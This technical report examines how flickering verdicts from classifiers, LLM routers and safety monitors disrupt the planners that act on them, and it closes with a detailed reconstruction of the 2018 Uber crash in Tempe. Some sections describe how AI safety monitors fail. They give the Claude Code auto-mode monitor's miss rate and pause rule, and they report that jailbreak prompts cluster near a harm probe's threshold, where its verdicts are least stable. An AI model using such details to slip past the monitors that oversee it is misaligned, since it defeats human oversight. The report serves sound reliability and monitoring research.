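# Unstable classifiers, routers and monitors, and the planners that act on their verdicts

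## Systems in which one learned component judges and another acts

Many AI systems split a task between a learned component that judges a situation and another component that acts on the judgment. The first, the upstream judge, may be a classifier that labels objects, a router that assigns requests to models, or a monitor that looks for signs of harm. The second, the downstream policy or planner, chooses what the system does next, such as issuing a steering command, sending a reply or running a line of code. Engineers usually rate a judge by how often it is right, which does not measure how often its output changes. Even when a judge is right nearly all the time, changes in its output can cause a planner to lose track of an object, reverse a manoeuvre or stop working.

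Self-driving cars have long had this structure. An object classifier labels what the sensors pick up, a tracker links the labelled objects from one video frame to the next, and a planner chooses a path and a speed. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) shows two scenes in which unstable detections caused errors in later components. In one, the detector's confidence in a vehicle fluctuated, the box around the vehicle flickered, and the tracker computed an abnormal speed as a result. In the other, the boxes around a stationary vehicle shook, which led to a forecast that the vehicle was about to merge into traffic.

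Services that run several language models use a router to save money, since a strong model costs more per request and many requests do not need it. The router is usually a classifier. As *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the router estimates the probability that the strong model would give the better answer, and sends the request to that model if the probability reaches a threshold the operator sets. Otherwise the cheaper model answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 includes a router that makes such choices in real time.

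Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a second model acts as a monitor, reviewing shell commands, web requests and other potentially damaging actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, when an action is blocked, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to do the job.

All three are compound AI systems, a term that the survey *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) traces to a February 2024 post on the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab's blog. That post, *The shift from models to compound AI systems* by Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), defines one as a system that tackles AI tasks with multiple interacting components, which may include several calls to models, search tools or other software. It contrasts such systems with a single statistical model, such as a network that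 predicts the next word, and names self-driving cars as a field that had already adopted the compound approach. The definition is broad enough to include a language model with a search engine attached, even if neither component judges anything. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives a description closer to the subject of this report, in which explicit control logic determines which component handles a given input. When that logic depends on a learned judge, instability in the judge also makes the control unstable.

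### Scores, verdicts and flips

Time runs in steps: video frames for a car, turns for a conversation, proposed actions for an agent. At step t the system receives an observation x(t), and the judge computes from it a score s(t), often a probability. A threshold τ turns the score into a verdict:

v(t) = 1 if s(t) ≥ τ, and v(t) = 0 otherwise.

The policy π then chooses an action from the observation, the verdict and its own memory m(t):

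a(t) = π(x(t), v(t), m(t)).

The memory might hold an object's past positions, or the conversation so far. The policy updates the memory at every step, using the verdict as one of the inputs. A wrong verdict can therefore do harm both through the action at step t and through what it adds to the memory or erases from it.

A flip is a change of verdict between two successive steps, v(t) ≠ v(t−1). The flip rate over T steps is the number of flips divided by T−1, the number of successive pairs. The same measure applies to inputs with no time order if they come in pairs that should get the same verdict, such as two wordings of one request. Video research uses similar measures. *OMR* (2024), a study of lane detection, classifies each lane in adjacent frames as stable, flickering or missing, where flickering means that the detector finds the lane in one frame but misses it in the other.

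A verdict should change when a pedestrian steps off the kerb, so a flip is not in itself an error. Flips cause trouble when they happen more often than the world changes.

The judge's false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through. For the Claude Code monitor, Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and a miss rate of 17% on 52 real actions that had overstepped what the user wanted. The miss rate is less certain because it is based on so few cases.

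Detection delay is the time between the start of a real event and the verdict that reports it. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) describes a system that issues advisories when a car approaches roadworks. The median timing error, early or late, was 1.3 seconds, in which a car at 90 km/h travels about 33 metres. The mean error was higher, at 2.7 seconds, because a few errors were very large.

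False-positive rate and miss rate don't depend on the order of the steps in a recording. Shuffling the steps, with each keeping its verdict and true label, leaves both rates unchanged but can change the flip rate a great deal.

### Equal accuracy, different numbers of flips

If a judge watches one pedestrian for 100 steps, the correct verdict is "pedestrian" at every step. A judge that gets five of those steps wrong has an accuracy of 95%.

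Suppose the five errors are isolated, with correct verdicts on both sides of each. Each error then causes two flips, one away from the right verdict and one back to it, which makes ten flips in 99 successive pairs, a flip rate of about 10%. If the same five errors instead form one block, say steps 41 to 45, there are only two flips, one at the start of the block and one just after it, and the flip rate is about 2%.

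In general, while the truth stays constant, errors that fall into b separate runs away from the ends of the recording cause 2b flips. Accuracy determines the number of errors but not b. If errors occurred independently at each step with probability e, two neighbouring verdicts would differ with probability 2e(1−e), which for e = 0.05 gives about 9.4 flips in 100 steps. But neighbouring video frames are much alike, as are neighbouring turns of a conversation, so there is little reason to expect independence, and the flips have to be counted. A judge that is wrong at all 100 steps never flips, so a low count does not prove that a judge is good.

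Real detectors show the same gap. Shan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Under Scrutiny*, tested 42 models and variants that draw a road map from a car's sensors as it drives. Two of the camera-based models, BeMapNet and MapTRv2, have the same accuracy score of 61.4. On the benchmark's overall stability score they get 81.9 and 73.9. One ingredient of that score, called presence, comes very near to the flip rate: a map element earns a full point if its confidence stays on the same side of the threshold in two frames, and half a point if it crosses. BeMapNet scores 100 on presence and MapTRv2 scores 91.5, which works out to a crossing in roughly 17 of every 100 pairs. (The frames in a pair may be several steps apart, so this is not quite a flip rate. An element that the model misses in both frames also counts as stable.)

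It is less clear how independent accuracy and stability are in general. Shan and colleagues call them "largely independent", yet the two scores have a correlation of about 0.6 across the twelve entries of their main table. Wang and colleagues likewise report "no evident correlation" for vehicle detectors, though the two scores also rise together in most of their table. The exceptions are better evidence that the two can diverge. The most accurate vehicle detector in that table, TransFusion, scores 79.00 on accuracy and 82.32 on stability, while a rival with almost the same accuracy, 78.82, reaches 84.90 on stability. Wang and colleagues also trained one detector to give consistent outputs for the same object across frames. This improved both scores over the original, but as they widened the gap between the frames that had to agree, accuracy fell from 75.57 to 74.54 and stability rose from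 85.42 to 86.00. Better accuracy probably brings some stability as a rule, but it doesn't guarantee any particular amount.

### Which planners each pattern harms

Whether ten flips are worse than two depends on what the policy does with a verdict. The table shows the effect of the two patterns of five errors on four simple policies.

| Downstream policy | Five isolated errors | One block of five errors |
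|---|---|---|
| Acts on each verdict alone | Five wrong actions, ten changes of action | Five wrong actions, two changes of action |
| Clears its memory at every flip | Ten restarts | Two restarts |
| Changes course only after three matching verdicts in a row | No effect | Five wrong actions, starting two steps late |
| Stops after three alarms in a row | Carries on | Stops |

Isolated errors do the most harm to a policy that is disrupted by each change in verdict. A change may jerk the steering wheel, or make the planner discard everything it had worked out about an object's motion, as in the fatal 2018 crash of a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona. Even one gap in detection can be dangerous for such a policy. In highway simulations in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the verdict flipped twice, as the car ahead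 vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds and then came back. The controller treated the returning car as newly detected and began to brake 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision.

The ranking reverses when the policy waits for repeated verdicts before acting. For example, a tracker that drops an object only after five missed detections in a row is unaffected by scattered misses, however many there are. A single run of five makes it lose the object, and the planner then acts as if the road were clear. Such runs are common on real roads because vehicles hide one another. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) shows an example in which a planner lost a road user behind another vehicle and planned a path across the hidden road user's course.

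False alarms can also last for many frames. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes tracking software that followed a nonexistent object for 19 seconds, or 39 frames, about 25 metres ahead of the car. The output flipped only twice, when the object appeared and when it disappeared. A rule that waits for a few matching frames would not have removed the phantom, which would probably cause needless braking for as long as it lasted. The order of errors also matters for coding agents. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, so five false blocks would pause it if they were consecutive but not if they were scattered.

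### Why separate tests miss the problem

Different teams often build the judge and the planner and test them separately. The judge's test compares each verdict v(t) with the true label y(t) and averages the results, which discards their order. The planner's test commonly uses y(t) as input, as if the judge were perfect, so the input changes only when the true label does. For the pedestrian in the example above, the input would not flip at all in 100 steps. When the two parts are combined, it may flip ten times, and neither test covers how the planner responds to that.

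*Patronus* (Pal, 2026) describes a driving planner developed in a simulator that supplied the exact position and speed of every nearby road user. Twenty times a second, the software checks, among other things, whether a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away, and if so it brakes fully. Pal calls the 1.5-second limit an initial engineering estimate and plans to replace it with one that depends on speed. The simulator does not test this limit against noisy perception. If noise from real sensors made the estimated time to collision waver between 1.4 and 1.6 seconds, the planner would switch full braking on and off even though the true situation had hardly changed. But even with perfect perception, the car spent 23% of its time steps waiting for a plan to get out of a deadlock, so a study would need to measure this kind of baseline before attributing stalls to an unstable judge.

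Testing with perfect input lets researchers separate faults of planning from faults of perception. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for agents in simulated homes and similar settings, gives its agents a perfect list of visible objects for this reason. In a side experiment on 45 tasks, success fell from 74% to 72% when the list omitted 20% of the objects, and to 64% when it omitted 40%. As the small first drop suggests, some planners tolerate a fair amount of bad input, but only testing perception and planning together can show which ones do.

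Retraining the downstream part on the new input does not always help. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) replaced a model that estimates depth from a pair of cameras with a better one, reducing the average error from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained the car detector that uses the depth estimates, but its precision fell from 39.91 to 38.75. The new depth model was better at close range and worse far away, and most cars in the data were far away. Although the experiment did not involve flips, the same lesson applies to them. An average over all errors can improve while the errors that matter downstream get worse.

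Faults of this kind can also stay hidden for a long time in deployed systems. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) examined 150 incidents in systems with several AI components. In 51% of them, the system kept producing wrong output while passing every health check, and operators took 4.2 days on average to notice, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. The incidents come from open-source projects and a small number of companies. They mostly concern stale search indexes, slow tools and mismatched data formats, so they are evidence about the connections between components in general, not about flipping verdicts.

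Wang and colleagues note that engineering teams compensate for detector flicker with extra filtering modules, whose settings someone usually tunes by hand. This tuning fits the settings to one detector's error pattern. For example, a tracker that tolerates three missed frames works well with a detector whose gaps last two frames. If a team switches to an equally accurate detector whose gaps are rarer but last five frames, the tracker will start to lose objects it used to keep.

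## Why a classifier's verdict changes from one moment to the next

A verdict flips when the margin between score and threshold, d(t) = s(t) − τ, changes sign. The further the score is from the threshold, the more it must change to flip the verdict.

As a rough model, suppose the score changes at each step by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the score is now a distance |d| from the threshold, the chance of a flip at the next step is Φ(−|d|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 50% for a score right at the threshold, 16% at a distance of one σ, 2.3% at two and about 0.1% at three. A classifier that gives many scores near its threshold will therefore flip more often than one whose scores are mostly far from it. The score may change because the input changed, or because the computation can return different scores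 for the same input.

### Scores close to the threshold

In *D²-Monitor*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how the chance of a flip depends on the margin. They studied diffusion language models, which start with a reply made of blanks and fill it in over a series of steps, instead of writing one word after another. At each step a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, scored whether the user's prompt was harmful. Because the prompt stayed the same, so did the right verdict, and every flip meant that the probe was wrong either just before or just after it.

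In all four models, scores close to the boundary were the most likely to cross it at the next step, and scores more than a small margin away almost never did. Scores that came near the boundary also tended to stay there for several steps, so the verdict probably flips in bursts.

The probe most often misjudged the prompts with many near-boundary steps. In one of the models, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 90% for prompts with no such steps and between 55% and 77% for those with the most. Attacks, meaning prompts written to get past safety classifiers, made up about 47% of the test set but 67% to 89% of the group with the most near-boundary steps. A monitor like this would probably change its verdict most often on attacks, where a steady verdict matters most.

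The exact figures may not apply to other language models, because the largest of the four models has 16 billion parameters and most language models don't refine a whole reply in this way. The link between margin and flips should still apply, because it holds for any judge that applies a threshold to a score that changes gradually.

### Small changes in the input

In video, sensor noise and small movements alter the input at every frame, even when nothing important has happened. In the work of Wang and colleagues, for example, the boxes around a stationary vehicle shook. The equivalent in text is rewording that keeps the meaning.

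In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested four language models on a decision much like routing. Each model read one condition from a rule and decided whether fixed code could check it or whether it needed a judge. For example, code can check whether a firm keeps its logs for 24 months, but not whether a disclosure is "adequate". The conditions came from sources such as the EU's AI Act, guidance from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, and the rules of a deployed credit agent.

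Rhodes treated a condition as borderline if the four models disagreed and as clear if they all agreed. One test reworded the conditions using neutral templates, without a language model. In another, a separate model wrote paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning. The table gives the share of conditions on which each model contradicted its own label.

| Model | Templates, borderline | Templates, clear | Paraphrases, borderline | Paraphrases, clear |
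|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 33% | 5% | 28% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 7% | 15% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 13% | 10% | 25% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 20% | 27% | 16% | 10% |

A judge that passes one kind of rewording test may fail another. The template test used 172 borderline and 60 clear conditions, and the paraphrase test used 134 and 48. Only Opus was clearly less stable on borderline conditions in both tests. Paraphrases affected Sonnet but templates hardly did, while GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern. Rhodes attributes this to GPT-4o's tendency to answer that nearly everything needs a judge. This tendency made the model look stable until the templates disrupted it. Llama was only slightly less stable on borderline conditions in either test, and under templates it gave inconsistent answers more often on the clear ones.

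The percentages are higher than a flip rate between two wordings would be, because a single contradiction among several variants was enough to count. "Borderline" also describes the models as a group, not any one model's score, so some borderline conditions may have been far from Llama's own boundary, which could explain its results. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and newer judges may be steadier.

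Rewording the judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. When Rhodes restated the definition of a checkable condition as a procedure, individual models changed between 6.6% and 16.3% of their labels, in no consistent direction.

### A transcript that grows

A monitor that watches a conversation or an agent often reads the whole transcript so far. Its input grows at every step, and its score can change even if the new text is irrelevant. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested this on five guardrails, which are models that classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, adds documents from a search to a model's prompt. Adding even one harmless, irrelevant document made the guardrails reverse some of their judgments.

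The experiment added documents rather than turns of conversation, so it is closer to a coding agent's work than to a chat. A coding agent's transcript fills up with files and search results that are irrelevant to whether the next action is safe. Most of the experiment used one search method and one collection of texts.

A verdict can also change because the new text is real evidence. A question about when a neighbour is usually away is weak evidence of bad intent on its own. It becomes stronger if the next message asks how to open the neighbour's back door, and weaker again if a third explains that the user is feeding the neighbour's cat. A good monitor might well change its verdict twice over those three messages.

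### The same input, run twice

A judge built on a language model can also give different verdicts on identical input. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model takes the most probable token, so the output should in theory be the same every time, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, but in practice it often varies.

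A classifier's verdict can change partly because computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the common double-precision format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ is 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 is 1. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) draws on an analysis by He and Thinking Machines Lab to explain why the order varies. A server handles requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch, which can vary with how busy the server is, can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The computation may be repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch their request joins. The model may therefore compute slightly different probabilities for the same request, and if two tokens are almost tied, it may pick a different one, which can change the verdict.

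*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this effect across several types of chip, models and batch sizes. The variation was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. When a judge answers "safe" or "unsafe" in one token, borderline cases fall in that middle range.

Estimates of the practical effect differ widely. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), Atil and colleagues found that accuracy on the same set of tasks could vary by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. Rhodes found much less variation when he repeated his labelling months later, also at temperature zero. GPT-4o reproduced 97.2% of its labels, Opus 99.0% and Llama 99.4%. This may be because his models gave only a short label, whereas in a long answer one changed token near the start can alter all the reasoning after it. The fourth model, Sonnet,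 did not reproduce its labels because its provider had upgraded it in the meantime, so a judge's verdicts can change even when its users change nothing.

Rerunning the three unchanged models changed about 1% to 3% of their labels, while rewording made two of them give conflicting labels on a third or more of the borderline conditions. The comparison is not quite fair, because the reruns included easy cases and compared only two labels for each condition. Even so, wording probably causes more flips than numerical noise in a judge that gives short answers at temperature zero.

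Operators can remove much of the noise if they accept the expense. *The Token Not Taken* points out that fixing the random seed makes the draw of tokens repeatable, but that removing the variation caused by batching takes special low-level code and a server designed for the purpose. Systems with such code have produced bit-for-bit identical output across repeated runs. This may be more consistency than a judge needs. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that differences between runs matter only if they affect the process the runs are part of. A judge may word its explanation differently each time, provided the verdict stays the same.

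A repeatable answer can still be wrong. In another of Rhodes's experiments, a model read the facts needed for a check from the same records five times at temperature 1.0. All five readings matched for 9 of the 13 conditions that code could check. They also matched for 5 of the 7 conditions that needed a judge, where identical readings give a false impression of certainty.

### Labels taken from a single run

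Some verdicts are unstable because of the classifier's training data. To train a router, developers often run each candidate model once on each query, score the answers, and label the query with the best model. In *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked how often that label would change if the models were run again. They took 200 queries from each of three benchmarks, reworded each query in five ways, and ran six models five times on every version, which gave 25 results per model for each query. In each of the 25 rounds, the winner was the model with the highest quality score after a small deduction for cost.

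The winner flip rate is the share of queries for which the 25 rounds did not all have the same winner. It was 97.0% on the graduate-level science set GPQA, 66.5% on the reading test DROP, and 64.5% on the mathematics set MATH-500.

These figures make the labels look less stable than they are, because a query counts as unstable if even one of its 25 rounds has a different winner. If the same model had a 97% chance of winning each round, and the rounds were independent, the chance of seeing more than one winner would still be 1 − 0.97²⁵, or about 53%. Some flips are also unimportant because of the deduction for cost. When two similarly priced models both answer correctly, a small difference in answer length can decide which wins.

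On DROP, the label from one round disagreed with the label based on the average of all 25 rounds 47.1% of the time, so a developer who ran each model once would have mislabelled nearly half the queries by that standard. Lowering the temperature did not reliably help. In a separate check, the winner flip rate was 70% at a temperature of 0.5, but 88% at both 0.3 and 0.7, and 90% at 0.9.

To test how such labels affect a router, Lai and colleagues drew 100 random training sets, each with one result per query and model, and trained a router on each. Routers of one design, GraphRouter, averaged 0.462 on GPQA, with a standard deviation of 0.025 between routers. Training on averages of repeated runs, with a penalty for models whose quality varied, raised the score to 0.496. Across seven router designs, this method did better in 40 of 42 comparisons. Training on three rewordings of each query, with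 three runs each, worked almost as well as training on all 25 results.

Noisy labels may cause a router to send the same request to a different model after retraining, though they do not by themselves change a finished router's verdict on a repeated request. They may also make the router more sensitive to small changes in its input. If half the training labels for a type of query favour the strong model and half the cheap one, a well-fitted router will give such queries a score of about 0.5. If the threshold is also near 0.5, a slight change in wording could flip the verdict.

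### Telling justified revision from noise

Suppose a monitor's score p(t) is its estimate, from the transcript up to step t, of the probability that the conversation is harmful. If the estimate is calibrated, then 30% of the conversations with evidence that earns a score of 0.3 really are harmful. A monitor that is calibrated in this sense at every step has no predictable drift:

E[p(t+1) | evidence up to t] = p(t).

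A monitor's expected next score should equal its present one, which makes the sequence of scores a martingale. If the present score is 0.3 but the next is expected to average 0.4, the monitor already has grounds for 0.4 and should give that score now. The score may still jump when a new message arrives, but nobody should be able to predict which way it will move on average. For example, if the score jumps to 0.8 whenever someone mentions a knife, and usually falls back to 0.2 once it becomes clear that they are cooking, then 0.8 was too high.

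Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, turned this property into a training method for classifiers that read a text piece by piece. Ordinary training compares the prediction at every step with the final label. That label is a poor guide early on, when much depends on how the text will continue. The new method uses the final label only at the last step, T. At each earlier step, the target is the prediction that a previous version of the model makes one step later. For a single text with label y, the loss is

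L = H(y, p(T)) + Σ H(p′(t+1), p(t)),

where the sum runs over the steps before T, p′ is the prediction of the previous version, and H is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a prediction fits its target. In practice the researchers blended predictions from several later steps with the final label, using a parameter λ. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary training.

The method helped most when the classifier had seen little text. After four tokens, it raised accuracy from 27.7% to 33.4% on newsgroup posts and from 30.5% to 33.7% on medical abstracts. With the full text, the differences were less than one percentage point, and ordinary training was slightly better on the newsgroup posts (89.0% against 88.5%). The method also made successive predictions closer together than ordinary training did. However, Maystre and colleagues measured the distance between predictions, not the number of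 flips, and their largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, so the benefit for a large safety monitor is still uncertain.

The same property makes it possible to test a finished monitor for excessive movement, even without knowing what the right score was at any step. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, Σ(p(t+1) − p(t))². They define uncertainty as p(1−p), which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. For a calibrated forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. To see why, take one step from p to p′ and subtract the fall in uncertainty from the squared change:

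(p′ − p)² − [p(1−p) − p′(1−p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

At the time of the forecast, p is known and the average of p′ is p, so the right-hand side averages zero. Summing over the steps gives the result for a whole run.

If a forecast starts at 0.1 and ends at 0 or 1 when the truth comes out, its uncertainty falls from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to zero, so its movement should average 0.09. In the simplest case, the forecaster learns the answer in one step. Nine times in ten the forecast drops to 0, a movement of 0.1² = 0.01, and one time in ten it rises to 1, a movement of 0.9² = 0.81. The average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. If the forecast instead goes from 0.1 to 0.4, back to 0.1, up to 0.4 and down to 0.1 again, these four jumps already add up to 4 × 0.3² = 0.36, four times the expected total, and the forecaster is still as uncertain as at the start.

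One such run does not prove that the forecaster is at fault, because the equality holds only on average over many runs. A calibrated forecaster could reach a movement of 0.36 in up to a quarter of them. Under Augenblick and Rabin's bound, a single run that starts at 0.1 counts as evidence at the usual 5% level only if its movement exceeds about 1.64, which would take 19 jumps between 0.1 and 0.4. For their main test, which pools many runs, they recommend a total movement of at least 3, or about 33 runs that start at 0.1.

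Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts of geopolitical events made by more than three thousand people. The forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. An algorithm's predictions of the winners of baseball games moved slightly too little. Prices on a sports betting market moved by about the right amount once the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

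Noise in a monitor's scores would cause excess movement. If each score contains an independent random error with standard deviation σ, every step adds about 2σ² to the expected movement. With σ = 0.05, the noise adds about 0.1 over 20 steps, which more than doubles the 0.09 expected of a run whose score starts at 0.1. A monitor that reacts slowly to evidence would show too little movement.

The test applies only when all the scores in a run are for the same question, such as whether a conversation is part of an attack. It does not suit a detector that reports whether a pedestrian is currently in the road, since the true answer can change from frame to frame. It is also insensitive to flips caused by very small changes in score. For a judge with a threshold of 0.5, a hundred flips between 0.49 and 0.51 add only 0.04 to the movement, though a planner that acts on each verdict would change course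 a hundred times.

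## The 2018 Tempe crash: a changed label erased the planner's memory

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. It was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h), with an employee in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

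The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software tracked her until the car hit her. But it kept changing her label, and after each change it predicted her path without using her earlier positions.

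### How a label became a predicted path

The software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. To predict where the object would go, it used a goal and a tracking history, the list of positions where the sensors had already detected the object. The goal depended on the object's label and location. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of driving along that lane.

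When the label changed, the software stopped using the history. In simplified form, if c(t) is the label at step t and x(t) is the measured position, the history H(t) available for prediction was:

H(t) = H(t−1) together with x(t), if c(t) = c(t−1);
H(t) = x(t) alone, if c(t) ≠ c(t−1).

A single position gives neither a speed nor a direction, so after a label changed, the software's prediction depended on the new label's goal. Objects labeled "other" had no goal. The software treated them as fixed at their current position and counted them as possible obstacles only if that position was directly in the car's path.

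Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no set goal either. The software could still predict that they would cross the road, but only from their observed velocity and only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians. To predict Herzberg's movement correctly, it would have needed to label her correctly and keep that label.

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and it is not clear why. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the software could not use that label for anyone away from a crosswalk, and one passage of the NTSB's final report suggests the same. But elsewhere the NTSB writes that the software could identify such pedestrians but could not assign them the goal of crossing mid-block. The published timeline lists labels without scores, so it does not show whether two labels had nearly equal scores.

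### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was in the right-hand of two through lanes, and Herzberg was crossing from left to right. The table follows the NTSB's timeline. "Left lane" means the through lane to the car's left.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Usable history | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None yet | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | No | Static, outside the car's path |
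| 4.2 | Vehicle | No | Static, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Yes | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Lost at each change | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | No | Static, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Yes | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | No | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | No | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path |

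The label first changed when the lidar detected Herzberg, 0.4 seconds after the radar had detected her and estimated her speed. The software treated the lidar detection as a new object whose speed it could not determine.

At 4.2 seconds the label returned to "vehicle", again without a history, and the software again predicted that the object would stay where it was. The label lasted 0.3 seconds, long enough to build up a short history, and the prediction changed to a vehicle driving along the left lane. Over the next second or so the label alternated several times between "vehicle" and "other", and the prediction alternated with it.

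Both predictions kept the object in the next lane, either stationary or driving along it, so the planner had no reason to slow down and the flips did not make the car swerve or brake. Anyone judging the software by how smoothly the car drove would have seen nothing wrong.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane. The label had just changed from "bicycle" to "other", so the software treated her as static and planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking in. At 1.2 seconds the label changed back to "bicycle", and the software predicted a bicycle travelling along the car's lane. This was also wrong, but it put the object fully in the car's path, and the software detected an emergency when it was already too late to steer around her.

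### How much the lost history mattered

Herzberg's movement was easy to extrapolate. She had just entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before the impact and was partly in the car's lane at 1.5 seconds. The lanes were 13.6 feet (4.1 metres) wide, so she was walking at roughly 1.7 metres a second. Projecting her path forward from 3.9 seconds at that speed puts her in the car's lane at the moment of impact. If the software had kept her earlier positions and given them enough weight, it could probably have predicted the collision more than three seconds ahead.

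It might not have given them enough weight, though. The "bicycle" label lasted from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before the impact, and for the last second of that period the software had a usable history. Herzberg was walking across the lane the whole time, yet the software kept predicting a bicycle riding along it. The goal attached to the label apparently outweighed the sideways movement in the history. Even if the classifier had labelled her a bicycle throughout, the prediction might still have been wrong.

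The NTSB gives three reasons for the wrong prediction: the software did not identify Herzberg correctly, it did not use the history of objects whose label had changed, and it had no goal for a pedestrian crossing mid-block. The crash records show that unstable labels repeatedly erased useful information, but not that steadier labels alone would have saved her.

### One second without braking

Uber was also concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve hard for no reason, so it used a rule called action suppression. The software declared an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the software didn't alert them when the delay began.

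If the danger remained after one second, the software checked whether braking within the two limits could prevent the collision. If so, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It did not brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

By definition, an emergency was a situation that braking within the limits could not resolve. If the hazard was real and stayed in the road, waiting made the necessary braking harder still. The car would therefore brake hard after the wait only if the danger had become smaller in the meantime, for instance because the object had moved away. (The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* had put it more simply, stating that emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was driving.)

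The one-second suppression began 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. In that second the car covered about 19 metres, which left between three and four metres to go. Its speed fell from 43.2 to 40.5 mph because it was approaching a planned right turn. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

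A rough calculation suggests what immediate braking could have achieved. At the start of the suppression the car was travelling at 19.3 metres a second and had about 22 metres to go. If the brakes had reached 7 m/s² instantly, the speed at impact would have been

v = √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres a second,

or about 18 mph. But under the limit of 5 m/s³, braking would have taken more than a second to build up to that level, and the car would still have hit her at somewhere between 30 and 35 mph. Removing the wait would have helped only a little unless Uber also let the brakes build up faster.

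The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the crash. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system began to brake 1.4 seconds before the impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software detected the emergency. It avoided the collision in 17 of the 20, because slowing the car gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three, the car was travelling at less than 10 mph when it hit her.

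Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so its results may be too favourable, but a physical test gives them some support. When Thatcham Research, a British organisation, drove a standard XC90 towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

Uber's software discarded an object's history too readily, as soon as its label changed. It also responded too slowly to danger, because a predicted collision had to last a full second before the car would react. Waiting for confirmation can filter out brief false alarms, but it delays the response to real danger by the same amount. In Tempe, the label changes had already used up most of the time available.

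### What Uber changed afterwards

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph. By then it had changed the software so that predictions used all of an object's previous positions, even if its label had changed. The software could also give a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. A wrong label could still suggest a wrong goal, but the software now kept the earlier positions that could contradict it.

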